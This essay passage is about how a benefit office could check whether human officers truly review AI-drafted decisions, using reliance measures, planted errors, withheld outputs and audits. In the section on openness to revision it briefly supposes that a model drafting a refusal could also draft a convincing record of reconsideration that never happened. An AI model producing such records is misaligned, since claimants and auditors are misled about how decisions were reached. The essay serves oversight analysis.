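*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half used a pair of measures designed for this problem. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the system's answer when the person was wrong at first and the system was right. For this officer it is 40 out of 40. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their own answer when they were right at first and the system was wrong. For him it is 30 out of 40, or 75%.

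These measures separate two kinds of missed error that the 60% detection rate combines. The officer let 20 system errors through. He had the right answer in 10 of those cases but gave it up, and in the other 10 he made the same mistake as the system from the start. More confidence in his own judgment would help with the first kind, but for the second he needs better training or more time with the file.

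An office can't easily copy the experiments, though, because calculating the figures requires someone to know the correct answers and officers to record their views first, which changes the way they work. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments. Raees and Papangelis add that the measures suit tasks with a fixed answer to accept or reject, and may not suit generative AI, whose output often has no single correct version. For example, a drafted refusal letter can reach the right result for a bad reason.

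For decisions about amounts, such as hardship fund awards, the office could use the weight of advice, which measures how far someone moves from their first figure towards the system's. Rosbach and colleagues adapted this measure for their study of pathologists. It is undefined when the system's figure matches the officer's first figure. Averaging it can also hide how officers use the advice, because an officer who always moves halfway has the same average as one who adopts half of the suggestions outright and rejects the rest, although the second may be judging each suggestion on its merits. Like the switch fraction, the weight doesn't depend on whether the advice was good.

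### Planting errors

The office can find out what the careful officer would do with a wrong answer by planting mistakes in the system's output and calculating her detection rate, the share of them she catches. Airports already do something similar with threat image projection, software that occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices.

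A few planted errors are enough to expose someone who never checks. An officer who catches 60% of errors will miss five in a row only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), so the office has good reason to look more closely at anyone who misses all five.

Comparing officers who do check is much harder. Suppose the office plants 20 errors and the selective officer catches 12. His detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result) runs from about 36% to 81%. A colleague who caught 8 would have an interval of about 19% to 64%. The office couldn't fairly promote one over the other on this evidence.

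Planting 100 errors would narrow the selective officer's interval to about 50% to 70%, if he still caught 60%. But he would then see 150 errors instead of 50, and might start to look harder. In an experiment reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. So a test with many planted errors could make officers seem more vigilant than they are in an ordinary week.

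To test whether officers take part in selecting the evidence, the office must plant errors that they can find only in the file. If it changes the score from 31 to 91 and leaves the draft refusal as it was, the officer who reads only the summary will notice that the two don't match. If it removes the specialist's caveat from the summary, he will notice nothing, because he never opens page 87 of the file, where the caveat appears. He would therefore pass as a careful reviewer in a test made up of obvious contradictions.

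Some faults are difficult to plant. If there is no correct sum to award from the hardship fund, the office can't plant a wrong one, but it can leave out a relevant bill and see whether anyone asks for it. It must also make sure no real claimant receives a planted refusal, perhaps by using closed files with the names changed. Officers may resent secret tests, so it would be fairer to tell them that the tests exist but not which files are involved.

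### Asking people for their reasons

Experiments often ask people about their trust, confidence and understanding. Raees and Papangelis conclude that the answers don't reveal whether people relied on the AI appropriately, since someone may trust a system highly just because it agrees with her. Asking officers to rate how carefully they check the system's output would be simpler than other methods, but it would have the same problem.

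Written reasons seem to be firmer evidence because they concern a particular case. An office could count how many decisions include them, or how many mention something missing from the summary. The value of this evidence depends largely on when the office requires reasons. In November 2024 the *Guardian* reported on Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, a UK Home Office tool that recommends action on immigration cases, using documents that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained. Officials reportedly have to give written reasons for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. The Home Office described the tool as rules-based rather than AI, and said that a human remained accountable for each decision. The procedure may have changed since.

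A rule that requires officials to explain only their rejections makes agreement easier, and it also leaves no record of why they agreed. If officials reject 30 recommendations out of 1,000, the department has explanations for those 30 and nothing for the other 970. It can show that someone thought about the rejections, but the acceptances are more in doubt, and the department can't tell from its records whether an official thought for an hour before agreeing or agreed at a glance.

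Requiring a reason for every decision would leave no blanks, but people can be wrong about their own reasons. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the switches, a failure the researchers called choice blindness. When they missed the switch, many readily explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the face in front of them had.

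In a later experiment, *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly reversed the wording of moral statements that people had just rated. Most participants accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it.

An officer who explains a refusal may similarly look at the letter, find the 200-metre walk and sincerely report that this persuaded him, when in fact he approved the refusal because the score was 31. The comparison is imperfect, because choosing between two faces takes seconds and little effort, whereas an officer who had spent 45 minutes on a file would presumably notice if someone swapped his award for a refusal. But the experiments do show that people can sincerely give a specific reason for a choice when that was not why they made it.

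Written reasons still help make the office answerable, because the claimant can reply to the reason she is given, whether or not it was the officer's actual reason. But they are poor evidence that the officer weighed the stated reason before he signed.

### What the counts leave out

None of these measures tests whether the officer was answering the right question. If the system is built around the wrong question about walking, an officer may override its answers at a healthy rate and catch most planted errors without ever asking how many bad days the claimant has.

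The options can disappear in the same way. The record will show whether he agreed with the draft, but not that he never considered writing to the specialist.

The office can detect such influence by withholding the system's output on a random sample of claims, giving officers only the file and the rule, and comparing those claims with the rest. If officers write to specialists in 20% of claims without the output and 10% with it, the system is probably narrowing the options they consider. If officers count bad days far more often without the output, the system is probably changing the question they try to answer.

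The comparison concerns officers in general, so it can't show whether the system influenced the decision about any one claimant. It may also underestimate the influence, because officers who have seen scores for two years may keep focusing on what the score measured after it is removed, like the intensive care clinician whose sense of danger had come to follow her monitor. New recruits, or officers from an office without the system, would make a better comparison, but they may differ in other ways.

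### Staged participation

Measures also change the behaviour they record. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control, an idea now called Goodhart's law. It predicts staged participation in the benefit office, where officers do whatever the measure counts without assessing the claim.

Officers can meet a ten-minute minimum per file by leaving the file open while they do something else, and they can meet a demand for written reasons by asking a language model for them. If managers decide that an override rate below 3% is suspicious, an officer with no time to read can reverse 30 decisions out of 1,000 more or less at random. He then becomes the random officer, and the office makes 77 mistakes instead of the 50 it would have made if he had accepted every recommendation.

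Organisations can also set targets that discourage participation. Cigna's medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, according to ProPublica. Debbie Day, a former Cigna medical director, alleged in a later interview, summarised by Managed Healthcare Executive, that a dashboard logged how long doctors took to review claims and that speed affected their raises and bonuses. Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors' work. If Day is right, Cigna had data that might have revealed a lack of review, and used it to reward doctors for working faster.

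Participation is harder to fake when errors are planted, because an officer has to look for mistakes to catch them. But if the planted errors always concern dates and names, he can learn to check those and skip the diary. The office has to keep changing the errors, and someone other than the managers who want a good score should probably write them.

### Looking for openness to revision

Since private thought is so hard to observe, it may be better to stop looking for it. Jing (2026) proposes this for scholarship in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*. When AI can produce a finished historical interpretation with real citations, its polish no longer shows that somebody tested it against the evidence. Jing suggests that readers look in the public record for signs that evidence and objections could change the conclusion, rather than try to work out whether the author really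 read, hesitated and understood.

Jing sets out five conditions. Readers must be able to identify who makes and maintains the judgment, and that person or group must be able to state the reasons for it. The judgment must be open to change in response to counterexamples, and someone must be able to weaken or withdraw the conclusion while it still has practical effect. Finally, a person or an identifiable body must bear the consequences if the conclusion is wrong. Nobody has to disclose private notes or every prompt, but the record should keep facts, AI output and the researcher's own interpretation separate.

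For the benefit claim, the record would identify the specialist's letter as a fact in the file, "symptoms variable" as the system's summary, and the refusal as the officer's conclusion from them. It would also include any changes he made to the draft, what evidence would have led to an award, and who can reverse the refusal. An auditor could follow that record without guessing at the officer's state of mind. People who favor the 1941 *Morgan* ruling, which shields officials from questions about how they reached a decision, could therefore accept this kind of record too.

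Jing concedes that people can forge drafts and keep records as a formality. A log may show only that a system ran, without showing that any evidence affected the result. The risk is greater with AI, because a model that drafts a refusal can also draft a convincing record of reconsideration that never happened. Evidence of actual changes is harder to invent. If claimants sent in relevant new medical evidence 200 times last year and the office changed none of its decisions, there is little reason to trust its promise to reconsider, even if its records look good.

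The proposal is conceptual, and Jing developed it for academic interpretation, where a conclusion can stay open for years, but a claimant needs money this month. It also partly shifts the question from whether someone helped form a decision to whether the decision can be reopened. An office could let officers approve refusals without reviewing them, reopen them promptly when claimants object, and meet most of Jing's conditions. That office would deserve credit for correcting itself, but no one would have judged the claims of people who never objected. To establish that participation was meaningful before the decision took effect, the record has to show that the evidence could have changed the draft before the letter went out.

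### Checklists and tests

Regulators have to turn these ideas into checks an auditor can carry out. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to assess compliance with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that overseers have been trained and warned about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. Alternatively, researchers can test empirically whether overseers notice and correct wrong outputs.

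The clicking officer's employer could satisfy every item on that checklist. The officer attended the course, knows that people trust machines too much, and has a stop button, though he has never pressed it. Langer and colleagues accept that checklists are efficient but warn that they may lead auditors to assume that oversight works. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that its own was the best possible.

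Empirical tests provide better evidence but cost much more. An organisation needs people who can design and interpret studies, which small firms may not be able to afford. Results from a hospital may not carry over to a benefit office, and it isn't clear how often to repeat a test when the software or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest that an auditor begin with a checklist and move on to testing if the results are unclear.

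That order makes sense if the checklist covers the right things. Warnings and training courses are easy to confirm but prove little. It is more useful to check whether the officer can open the original file, whether he can decide differently from the draft, and how many claims he has to decide in a day. The ICO and the Dutch regulator look for similar conditions. A bad answer on any of them can settle the matter. For example, an officer without access to the file can't have checked it. If all the answers are good, the auditor still has to find out whether the officer uses the access, discretion and time he has.

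### What would be worth paying for?

No single measure can show whether participation was meaningful, but several quick ones and a few slower ones would together catch most of what each misses. Suppose the benefit office has ten officers who each decide 1,000 claims a year, and each file takes 45 minutes to read in full and decide. That takes them 7,500 hours a year. The office could add the following checks, assuming each planted error takes two hours to prepare.

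| Check | Amount | Extra hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of time spent and documents opened | Every claim | Very few |
| Planted errors that only the file reveals | 5 per officer | About 140 |
| Fresh decisions on claims where the officer agreed with the system | 40 per officer | 300 |
| Claims decided without the system's output | 20 per officer | Up to 150 |

This comes to about 590 hours, or 8% of the time needed to read everything. The office could use the logs to identify officers who can't have read the files. It could use the planted errors to tell the careful officer from the clicking one, which it couldn't do from their ordinary results. The 400 fresh decisions would contain about 8 errors if all ten officers were as good as the selective officer, and about 20 if they all clicked, so the office could judge its review process as a whole. The claims decided without the output are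 the only check on framing. With 200 of them, the office could detect a ten-point difference in how often officers write to specialists, but not a two-point one.

If the office could make only one addition to its logs, planted errors would probably be the most useful. They are less useful in an office that mostly decides matters with no correct answer, which would learn more by withholding the output. In either case, the office should use the logs to raise questions, not to award bonuses, or officers will soon learn to produce logs that look good.

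The programme measures officers and offices, but the claimant wants to know about her own refusal. An officer who catches 60% of planted errors may still have skimmed her file. The best evidence she could have is a note he made before approving the letter, identifying the page that counted most against refusal. He might have written it carelessly or had a model write it, but if it doesn't mention page 87, she can point that out and the office will have to answer her.
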